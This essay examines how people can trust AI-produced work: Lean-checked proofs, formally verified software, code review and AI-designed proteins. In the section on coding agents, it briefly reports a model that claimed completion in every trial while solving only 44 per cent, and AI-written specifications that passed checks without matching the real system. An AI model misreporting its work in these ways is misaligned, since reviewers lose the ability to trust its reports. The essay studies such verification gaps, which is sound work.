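Alpöge's archive contained 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). In the accompanying note, Alpöge admitted he had not mastered large parts of the mathematics. The Lean community certified the code against the four questions in Buzzard's post.

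Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Alpöge did not have to write the formal statement, because Mathlib already had one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The statement is that if the zeta function ζ(*s*) = 0, then *s* has real part 1/2 unless *s* is 1 or a negative even number (the function's "trivial" zeros). The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the statement excludes that point.

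A bad definition of the zeta function could have made a proof of the hypothesis worthless. The series 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … defines the function only where the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. If a library used the series in that region and set the function to 1 everywhere else, the function would have no zeros at all. The claim that all its zeros lie where Riemann said would then be vacuously true, and could be proved in one line. Maier describes a useful cross-check, in which volunteers combined the new proof with older Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. By this inequality, the divisors of any whole number *n* above 5040 add up to less than *e*^γ *n* log log *n*, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. A reader can understand that statement without trusting anyone's definition of ζ.

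The code must also compile. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled them separately, and others followed. Before these checks, nobody outside Anthropic could rule out that the archive was 17 million lines of text that only looked like a proof. Because Lean code can run programs while it compiles, volunteers also compiled the files in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, and got the same exported proof as before.

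An intermediary may not have enough computing power to compile such a proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for code he had not seen compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking a producer's proof on the producer's computer is awkward even if nothing goes wrong. Rubinstein avoided this problem by checking the Riemann proof on his university's servers.

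The code could also prove something other than what its headline suggests. Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could redefine a symbol or reuse the name `RiemannHypothesis` for an easier claim, and nobody would find it by reading. The community therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that exact statement. Sutherland also found that the archive's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one and that the theorem depended on only the three standard axioms.

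Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. After the summer, the volunteers wanted as many checkers as they could get.

| Checker | How independent it is | Result on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | The reference version | Accepted all 175,187 files one at a time; its run on the exported proof was unfinished on 22 November |
| nanoda | Written separately, in Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes |
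| lean4lean | Written in Lean, closely following the official kernel | Accepted every file, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| con-leche | Written in Lean, with its own consistency proof | A new version accepted the export in just over three minutes; the version shipped with Lean could not handle one definition |
| con-ron | A Rust translation of con-leche | Accepted the export by 22 November; the version shipped with Lean could not handle the same definition |

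The community announced its verdict in a joint statement at 13:55 on 21 November and listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. According to Maier, that kernel was still checking the full export the next morning. The last stage of comparator, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, was also still running. The two accounts may refer to different runs. The official kernel had already accepted every file, and other kernels had accepted the export, so the unfinished run was unlikely to change the verdict. Still, a principal who read only the joint statement would have thought the checking was complete.

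A shorter proof soon made the point moot. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines with the same theorem statements. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that by the next day comparator had matched the statements and all six kernels, counting a hardened version of the official one, had accepted the proof.

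### Who the public now relies on

The public would have had to wait for number theorists to read an ordinary proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland and Rubinstein are number theorists, but running these checks didn't require that expertise. Confidence in the theorem rests on the people who vetted Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and on those who maintain the kernels, most of whom could not referee a paper on the subject. According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from end to end two days after the release.

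Claude found the proof and wrote both con-leche and its consistency proof, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These ties between the checks and the proof's author matter less than they would with human referees, because Claude Code only starts programs and reports their output. Sutherland published the files, logs and digital fingerprints, so anyone who doubts a report can repeat the check. Repeating it with con-leche takes about 50 gigabytes of memory, which many university departments can provide. A sceptic should give more weight to the results from nanoda and the official kernel, which existed before con-leche, even though only con-leche has a consistency proof.

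Most people will not rerun a proof check. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), writes that he believes theorems verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He says he knows such a result only after he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians know rather few of the theorems they use. Friedman is right that readers who rely on a certificate are trusting an authority, but this authority is easier to test than a referee's.

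### The objection of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal verification could not make programs as trustworthy as theorems. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) summarises their argument that mathematics gets its certainty from a social process, in which people read proofs, discuss them and find the mistakes. In their view, formal verifications never go through that process because they are long, mechanical and unreadable, so people have less reason to trust them. Many people have since treated the success of proof assistants as a refutation of this argument.

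*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) revives the argument against AI-written proofs. It argues that formal verification doesn't end doubt, since anyone who trusts a proof because of the proof checker's kernel must also trust the compiler that built the kernel, and whatever built that compiler. The paper cites a 1984 warning by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, who showed that a compiler can insert a back door that appears nowhere in a program's source code. It treats the Collatz episode as confirmation, and predicts that most flaws will go undetected because there are so many generated proofs.

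This regress has no logical end. Even con-leche's consistency proof depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. In practice, though, a result becomes harder to doubt as it is checked in more ways. A back door in Lean's compiler could corrupt con-leche but not nanoda, which the Rust compiler built. The tools could make the Riemann certificate wrong only if programs in different languages all failed on the same proof, and presumably somebody would have had to arrange that. Kumar's proof shows that this can happen with two checkers, one of them out of date, but it is much less plausible with five, including two whose checking method comes with a proof.

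The argument about volume is weak for kernels. A kernel checks the ten-thousandth proof as thoroughly as the first, and wrongly accepting one doesn't affect theorems that don't depend on it. The argument is much stronger for the people who have to read statements, since they get tired and there are few of them. The paper also objects to the claim on Lean's website that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness in mathematical proof". It is right to object, but the reason should be that even a perfect kernel would accept the false twin primes above.

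*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* argues that this second difficulty persists because a computer can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if somebody first writes the question formally, which raises the same doubt about that version. At some point, a person has to judge whether the symbols mean what mathematicians mean. The paper credits the underlying point to the philosopher James Fetzer, who made it in the 1980s about programs and the physical machines that run them.

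The Riemann hypothesis is about the easiest case for judging whether a formal statement says what it should. Its statement takes one line, depends on a definition that many people know, and can be checked against equivalents such as Robin's inequality. The process by which people examined it was social in the sense De Millo and his colleagues meant, although it covered only the statement and not the proof. For the finite simple groups, the same process would have to cover 5,600 lines that, as far as Buzzard knows, nobody has carefully checked. An outsider told that Lean had verified both theorems would have much better grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis.

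Readability is also less of a safeguard than the 1979 argument implies. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres notes that within about eight hours, several people had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had found in the proof. A long human proof can become public when only one or two people have read much of it.

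The remaining complaint is that a verified proof is of little use if nobody understands it. Formalisation can sometimes help people understand a proof. In a presentation on Lean, its developers recall that the team working on Scholze's theorem simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze said Lean had helped them find their way through. Rubinstein is attempting something similar for the Riemann proof. His guide, written with three companies' AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it proves outright. If he or someone else completes such an account, mathematicians will learn the proof from it and probably never open the Lean files. The certificate does not cover that account, so number theorists will have to referee it in the ordinary way.

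## AI-written software: specifications, reviewers and maintainers

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states, even though no one has proved it. Most programs have no comparable statement, only documentation, tests and users' expectations. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, an engineer has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations count as a single step, because different answers give different theorems. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares software to a car. Engineers can describe precisely what a database should do, as they can with an engine, but they have no formula for a good user interface, just as they have none for a good car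 seat.

Programs also act on the world. A payment program that repeats a step charges a customer twice, whereas a wrong proof can harm nobody until someone relies on it. Unlike a theorem, which stays proved, a program changes, and a proof about one version may not hold for the next.

### Specifying a sorting routine

Sorting a list of numbers is one of the simplest things a useful program can do. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A proof assistant would rightly accept a proof that the routine is correct.

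An obvious repair is to require that every number in the input also appear in the output. The empty list now fails, but a routine that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 still passes, although it has lost a number. The usual specification therefore has two conditions:

- for any positions *i* < *j*, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*];
- every value occurs as many times in the output as in the input.

A specification for a sorting routine might require that the output be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. For numbers, only one list satisfies both conditions. For customers sorted by surname, the conditions don't determine which of two Smiths comes first, which matters if the list was already in order of first name. They also don't limit the running time. A routine that tries every possible order until it finds the right one meets the specification, even though twenty numbers have about 2.4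 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. A routine that also emails the list to a third party would meet it too.

Anyone who knows what the list is for can find gaps like these as well as an expert in proof can, by imagining the worst program that would still pass.

### Proving that programs do not crash

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem found a way to avoid writing a new specification for every program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. All of them were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that does *fuzzing*, which means running code on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Somebody had already written a small program to feed inputs to each part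 of a library being tested. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted these tests into specifications automatically. Each specification covers every input up to a limit, rather than only the inputs that the fuzz test tries.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 entry points and any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or the failure of a check that its programmers wrote into the code. This holds for single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a type that few personal computers have. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes a proof about one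 complete program for x86, a processor design that is far more common and harder to model.

The people who wrote the fuzz tests in effect wrote the specifications, though they had a different purpose in mind. This is partly reassuring, because neither Claude nor Anthropic could choose an easy property for each library. But someone still has to check that the tests were converted correctly and that the models behave like real machines. Anthropic published components that are assumed to be correct in the proofs and invited outsiders to verify the work. Until someone does, a principal who relies on the proofs is relying largely on the two companies.

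A no-crash specification is also a modest requirement. A program that reads XML files, discards them and exits would satisfy it unless the original test contained a check that detected the problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such faults, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

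Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that reads XML. If code had to be fixed before a proof could be completed, the proof applies to the fixed code, and people who use the standard version gain nothing until the library's maintainers accept the change.

Reports of AI verification often compare it with seL4, the core, or kernel, of an operating system (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the usual figures of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Anthropic's project took a few weeks. If all fifteen people named on its announcement had worked full time for four weeks, that would be little more than one person-year, excluding any earlier work on tools.

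The saving is impressive, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 team specified what the system should do and proved that the code did exactly that, which took years of expert work on the specification, as Tolmach and Klaus point out. Claude's 180 million lines of proof establish much less about each library. A Google project from November comes closer to seL4's goal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that code from the messaging service Signal provides several of the security guarantees its designers intended. The proof covers a small test program that handles one-to-one conversations, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

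| Software | What the proof establishes | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The C code does what its specification requires, for every input | 200,000 |
| 239 entry points in 123 libraries | No crash on inputs under 64 MB, on a modelled RISC-V machine | about 180 million |
| Signal test program | Selected security guarantees, in compiled code for ARM processors | about 6.5 million |

### Bugs outside the proof

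A test in April 2026 showed what can go wrong even when a proof is sound. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a new version of the compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that it worked. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. That theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that left the data unchanged, but other proofs in the project cover the compression method.

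kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blog's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and then set a Claude agent to attack it. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, and two bugs elsewhere.

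One bug was in the part that opens ZIP files. Nobody had proved anything about this part, and it used the size stated in a file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory for every compiled Lean program. Lean's proofs depend on the assumption that the runtime works. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. Numbers in this calculation start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23, and the program could then write far past the end of them.

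A proof about a whole compiled program covers the runtime's code, so it has to deal with the second kind of bug. This is a good reason to verify compiled programs, as Anthropic, Google and Zellic did. Doing so does not help with the first kind of bug if nobody thinks to include the ZIP reader.

Buyers can easily miss such boundaries. In February 2026, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells verified code. In *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith. Cryspen answered with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification. A customer who had read only the word "verified" could not have known which parts of the code it applied to. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name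 the property they have proved, which would be an easy improvement.

### Code that people still have to read

Most AI-written code comes without a proof, and a colleague or maintainer is supposed to review it. Many developers don't check it thoroughly before passing it on. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026). Ninety-six per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48 per cent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. The true share may be lower, since people tend to overstate their good habits.

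Review has also become slower. Faros AI (2025), in *The AI Productivity Paradox*, analysed activity records from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. Where teams used AI heavily, developers merged 98 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), the average pull request was more than twice as large, and the time spent in review rose by 91 per cent. Teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways, and some of the extra review time may be waiting rather than reading. Faros also sells software for measuring this kind of activity. Still, larger and more frequent changes would probably produce a queue.

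Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 84 per cent, and merged more than half of those unchanged. This could mean that the code was good or that the reviewers were lenient. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI models, suggests that careful reviewers would have found more to object to. Four maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes to their projects and would have turned down about half of those that had passed the automated tests. Some of their objections concerned style. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the share would probably be smaller today.

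To learn how many defects reviewers miss, researchers need code whose defects they already know, and such studies are less common. In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes. Nobody found all seven, and the average was between two and three. AI gives reviewers limited help. Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recorded 29 experienced reviewers at work, some of whom began with a review written by a language model. Those reviewers concentrated on the code the model had flagged. They found more low-severity problems than the others but not more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. This is another example of correlated error, because a reviewer who starts from the model's list is likely to miss what the model missed.

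### Faults that a reviewer cannot see

Part of the difficulty is that reviewers may have too little information to judge a change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a typical case in which an AI agent has finished a change, the tests pass and the reviewer reads a compact list of altered lines. The reviewer may be unable to tell from this list whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters, or which of the agent's decisions carried the most risk. An agent's report that it has finished is also weak evidence. In one experiment that Jarmak reports, a model submitted work in every trial, but an independent check showed that it had solved the task in only 44 per cent of them.

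Suppose an AI agent speeds up a company's website by storing each employee's permissions for an hour instead of looking them up every time. The change is a few lines long, the pages look the same and every test passes. But an employee who is dismissed just after logging in can still open confidential files for up to an hour. To catch the fault, a reviewer would have to think of that sequence, which is easier for someone who built the permission system than for someone reading a few new lines at the end of the workday.

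Reading more of the code would help catch accidental faults like this one, but it helps less against an author who chooses where to put the fault.

### The xz Utils backdoor

Nearly every version of Linux includes xz Utils, a set of compression tools. In 2021 Lasse Collin was maintaining it largely alone and without pay. That autumn somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches. The following spring, accounts with almost no other history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand it over to someone else. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By 2023 Jia Tan could add code and publish releases.

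In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor. On some Linux systems it would have let anyone with the right key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. Part of the backdoor was in the release package but not in the public source history, so a volunteer who read every recorded change would not have seen all of it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor by accident. While measuring performance on a test version of Debian Linux, he noticed that logins took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and announced his findings on 29 March 2024. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions, which had mostly reached only test releases. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

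Companies all over the world relied on Linux distributors, who relied on Collin, who relied on Jia Tan, a stranger with two years of good work. That work was evidence of competence, but Collin also needed to know Jia Tan's intentions. One person or group may have written all the complaints that seemed to come from several users. Freund had no formal role in checking xz. He could investigate because the program ran on his own machine and slowed it down, and he might have missed a faster backdoor.

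A proof that the software never crashes would not have ruled out the XZ Utils backdoor, since a working backdoor doesn't crash the program. AI may also make the social part of such an attack easier. Jia Tan spent years writing patches and polite emails to win the trust of one project's maintainers, and an attacker with AI agents could attempt the same with hundreds of projects.

Maintainers also have more bug reports to read. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by 22 May 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, but only 97 fixes had been made. By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, of which the company knew that maintainers had patched 629. Some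 of the rest were recent, and Anthropic may not hear of every fix. Still, a maintainer with dozens of genuine reports has good reason to welcome a capable volunteer, as Collin did.

### Who writes the specification

Proofs could spare reviewers some of this work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and would then prefer that code to handwritten code. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people can leave the long, mechanical part of an argument to the checker and do the short part themselves, deciding whether the statement is the one they meant. The Signal proofs fit this description, since their 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor model, a ratio of about 250 to 1.

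Those 26,000 lines would still fill a book of some 500 pages, and few people understand both cryptography and Lean well enough to read it critically. But those few can read it once on everyone's behalf, and later readers can start from what earlier ones questioned, whereas code review has to begin again with every change. One specification can also serve many programs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* proposes to generate specifications for whole classes of task, so that more tasks can be checked without extra human work for each one. The conversion of fuzz tests did something similar, but only for a weak property.

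Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company and so have an interest in the matter, collect evidence against letting AI write the specification as well as the code without supervision. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the general method, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In the same benchmark, leading models scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the real program. Another study found that some AI-written specifications for code in the Rust language accepted wrong outputs, and that AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

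Proofs seem to move the bottleneck to the people who write and read specifications, but whether this is an improvement depends on the software. Compression, cryptography and file formats have public standards, change slowly and serve millions of people, so a few experts could reasonably spend months on one specification. A company's holiday-booking system has none of these advantages. The staff who use it know its rules from memory, and writing them all down might take longer than reviewing the code.

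Public authorities could write some specifications themselves. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a named authority publish its rules in a form a computer can check, and that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each answer. The paper demonstrates this with tax calculations, among other cases. Taxpayers would then depend on whoever drafted the formal rules, and the scheme does not cover whether those rules are correct. If the published rule for a tax credit contained a mistake, every program that complied with it would repeat the mistake and still produce a valid proof.

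## AI-designed proteins: laboratory tests and restricted knowledge

Scientists check a designed protein by making it and measuring what it does, and each measurement holds only for the conditions of that test. A proof about a program can cover every input that its specification allows, but nobody has a complete specification of a cell or a patient, so nobody can prove in the same way that a new protein will attach to a tumour cell without harming the patient's kidneys.

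A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it can attach to. Much recent AI design work aims to produce *binders*, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a receptor on the surface of a cell. Design software proposes a shape and a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it, and computer filters discard most candidates. A company then makes DNA that encodes the rest, and cells or cell extracts make the proteins from it. A laboratory measures whether the proteins bind to the target. A binder intended as a medicine must also do something useful in living cells and prove safe in animals and people.

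### From a sequence to a patient

| Stage | Who can do it | Time and cost | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer filters | Anyone with open-source software and rented processors | Hours or days; about $10,000 for one target, including the design work | That the protein binds, or that anyone can produce it |
| Synthesis and production | DNA companies, then most biology laboratories | A day for short pieces of DNA, about a week for a whole gene, then some days for the protein | That the protein binds |
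| Binding test | Contract laboratories and many academic ones | Usually weeks; very roughly $100 per design | That binding has any useful effect |
| Test of function in cells | Specialists in the disease or type of cell | Weeks or months; costs vary widely | That the protein works in a body |
| Safety tests | Toxicologists, doctors and regulators | Years; millions of dollars or more | That there are no rare or late harms |

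The $10,000 is the AI model's computing budget for each campaign against a single target in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). The synthesis times come from *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report by the research consortium EBRC. The figure for binding tests is a rough midpoint from the website Live in the Future. According to the site, it may be half as high at cheap academic laboratories and can be five times as high for the most demanding contract work. The figures for the last two stages are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

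A design can pass one test and fail the next for reasons the first could not reveal. A binder may attach to a receptor without blocking it, stick to a dozen other proteins, clump in storage or provoke an immune reaction. Different people check for each of these faults, so whether an output is correct and whether it is safe are more separate judgements here than in mathematics.

### When the designer and the filter share a model

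Structure predictors such as AlphaFold estimate a protein's shape from its sequence and give the estimate a confidence score. To filter a design, a researcher gives the predictor the sequences of the binder and its target. The design passes if the predictor places the binder where the designer intended, with high confidence. But design programs and predictors were trained largely on the same public archive of protein structures. If both have learned the same error about what makes two proteins stick together, the design program will produce flawed designs that pass the filter.

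In *SeedProteo* (2025), a design counts as successful if its scores from SeedFold, a predictor from the same model family, meet set thresholds. *CODesign* (2026) also defines success by a predictor's scores but uses different thresholds. For instance, it requires the predicted binder to deviate from the design by less than 1.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), while *SeedProteo* allows the whole complex to deviate by up to 2.5. Readers therefore cannot compare the two success rates, and neither rate estimates how many designs would bind in a laboratory.

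*Is Retrieval All You Need?* (2026) tested whether binder shapes taken from a database of known structures, rather than newly generated, could pass such a filter. Of the 256 resulting complexes, 176 (69 per cent) passed. The paper acknowledges that some of the retrieved structures were almost identical to the known answers. The pass rate fell to 25 per cent for the target with the most distant match. The result therefore shows that a high pass rate is possible with very little that is new, but it is not evidence that retrieval is a good design method.

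Predictors are still useful for choosing what to test. Shanehsazzadeh first tried several on a public set of 3,532 designs, 391 of which laboratories had confirmed as binders, and found that averaging three predictors ranked the designs better than any one of them. In the later campaigns, the average score separated binders from non-binders reasonably well among designs for the same target, but was much worse at predicting which targets would fail. None of the 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, bound, while 54 of the 90 for VEGF-A, a growth factor, did. Yet the median score for VEGF-A was 0.72, only slightly above the medians of 0.68 to 0.70 for MBP and two other targets for which few if any designs bound.

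Adding more predictors helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In the endorsement calculation, the added predictors are like readers who have seen the first reader's report. Seven predictors that were not used to rank the designs identified binders slightly better than the three that were. This may reflect some independence, but the tested designs had all scored well with the original three, so those predictors' scores varied less and were less useful for telling binders from non-binders.

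Laboratories also rarely test the designs that a filter rejects. *ProtDBench* (2026), which compares predictors' verdicts with laboratory results, includes a set of designs that a version of AlphaFold had already filtered. From that set, researchers can count how many approved designs failed, but not how many good designs the filter rejected. To find out, a laboratory would have to pay to synthesize designs that are expected to fail, and few want to.

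### What counts as a success

Shanehsazzadeh works for Anthropic. In the study, two Claude models designed binders against 16 targets. The models chose where on each target the binders should attach, ran open-source design software and delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign. Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs without knowing which model had produced them or how it had ranked them. One target clumped during the tests, so Shanehsazzadeh excluded its 120 designs. 354 of the remaining 1,320 designs bound to their targets.

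The standard measure of binding strength is the *dissociation constant*, the concentration at which half the binding sites are occupied, so a lower number means tighter binding. Depending on the threshold and on what one counts, the same experiment supports very different claims:

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Targets with at least one binder | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Top-ranked designs that bound | 20 of 41 (49%) |
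| All designs that bound | 354 of 1,320 (27%) |
| The same, with the excluded target's designs as failures | 354 of 1,440 (25%) |
| Designs that bound more tightly than 100 nanomolar | 194 of 1,320 (15%) |
| Designs that bound more tightly than 1 nanomolar | 42 of 1,320 (3%) |
| Designs with a demonstrated biological effect | None tested |

The paper reports nearly all of these figures, and none is dishonest. A laboratory that can afford to test only one design per target should care about the 49 per cent, while a company looking for a drug will care more about the bottom three rows. Newspapers will probably print the figure chosen by the press office.

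Even deciding whether a design had bound required some interpretation. The two laboratories' own verdicts agreed on 1,099 (89 per cent) of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Because most designs failed, the verdicts would have agreed on about 62 per cent by chance. Shanehsazzadeh wrote the rule for resolving disagreements after both laboratories had reported, which left some room to choose a favourable one. But Anthropic released the measurements, so outsiders can apply a different rule. Using Adaptyv's verdicts alone, for example, would give 336 binders instead of 354.

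pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reported the study to the pharmaceutical industry. Shanehsazzadeh had run no matched campaign by human experts and expressly did not claim that Claude's designs were better than an expert would obtain with the same tools. The headline presumably rests on a comparison with six open competitions, whose entrants included non-experts. Claude's designs bound more often than the entries on four of the six targets, with no clear difference on the other two. The results of four competitions were also in Claude's reading material, though pharmaphorum notes that its instructions ruled out starting from existing binders.

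Success in the competitions depended heavily on the target and the test. The first four rows below are Shanehsazzadeh's counts of entries that were new designs rather than modified versions of known proteins.

| Competition or study | Designs tested | Definition of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREM2, an immune receptor | 94 | Measurable binding | 36 (38%) |
| Nipah virus protein | 666 | Measurable binding | 69 (10%) |
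| EGFR, a cancer target | 284 | Measurable binding | 20 (7%) |
| RBX1, part of an enzyme | 245 | Measurable binding | 9 (4%) |
| EGFR, one round, all entries | 400 | Tighter binding than an approved antibody | 2 (0.5%) |
| Bits to Binders | 12,000 | Growth of engineered immune cells | 707 (6%) |
| ProteoCraft, against an interferon receptor | 9 that could be produced | Measurable binding | 4 (44%) |

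*Crowdsourced Protein Design* reports that the 2024 EGFR contest tested 601 proteins over two rounds. In one round, only two of 400 designs beat the cancer drug cetuximab. Cradle, the company that won that round, describes it in *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity*. Cradle improved an existing antibody, so its win is weak evidence about AI systems that design binders from scratch.

Bits to Binders used a more demanding test than binding. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* reports that the organisers put each design into a receptor on human immune cells and looked for designs whose cells multiplied in response to CD20, a protein found on some cancers. Teams' success rates ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 per cent. The organisers then tested the best candidates one at a time, including whether the cells killed their targets. These tests are much closer to treatment than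 a binding test is, but they were still done on cells in a dish.

*ProteoCraft* (2026) reports four successes among nine designs, a sample so small that the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 19 and 73 per cent. The nine include only designs that the laboratory produced in sufficient quantity. If the laboratory had tried to produce 20, the success rate per design ordered would be 20 per cent. The Claude study, by contrast, counted a design that the laboratory could not produce as a failure.

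Even a much larger experiment can leave the success rate unclear. Manifold Bio, a drug company, announced that it had tested a million designs from an NVIDIA program against 127 targets and found "specific binders" for 68 per cent of the targets. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* describes what is apparently the same experiment and lists hits for 115 targets, or 91 per cent. The figures probably differ because Manifold left out designs that also bound to other targets. A drug developer needs the lower figure, since a protein that binds indiscriminately is useless as a medicine and possibly dangerous.

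Adaptyv measured binding in the Claude study and in every competition except Bits to Binders. Using one laboratory makes results easier to compare, but a systematic fault in its method would affect most of the public evidence. The second laboratory in the Claude study was therefore worth paying for. Measurements also vary within one laboratory. Adaptyv measured the winning RBX1 entry at 26 nanomolar during the competition and at 45 nanomolar when it retested the same protein alongside Claude's designs.

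### Who looks for dangerous designs

A binding test cannot show whether anyone should make a protein. That judgement falls mainly to DNA synthesis companies, because nearly every design has to pass through one of them. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the companies' role to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Software for voluntary screening followed in the mid-2000s.

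A screening company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches. Somebody then checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the flagged order. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes the sequence check as a limited test that rules out known dangers and close variants, and argues for software that predicts what a sequence does. AI design tools make the limitation more serious because they can propose proteins that resemble a natural one more in shape than in sequence.

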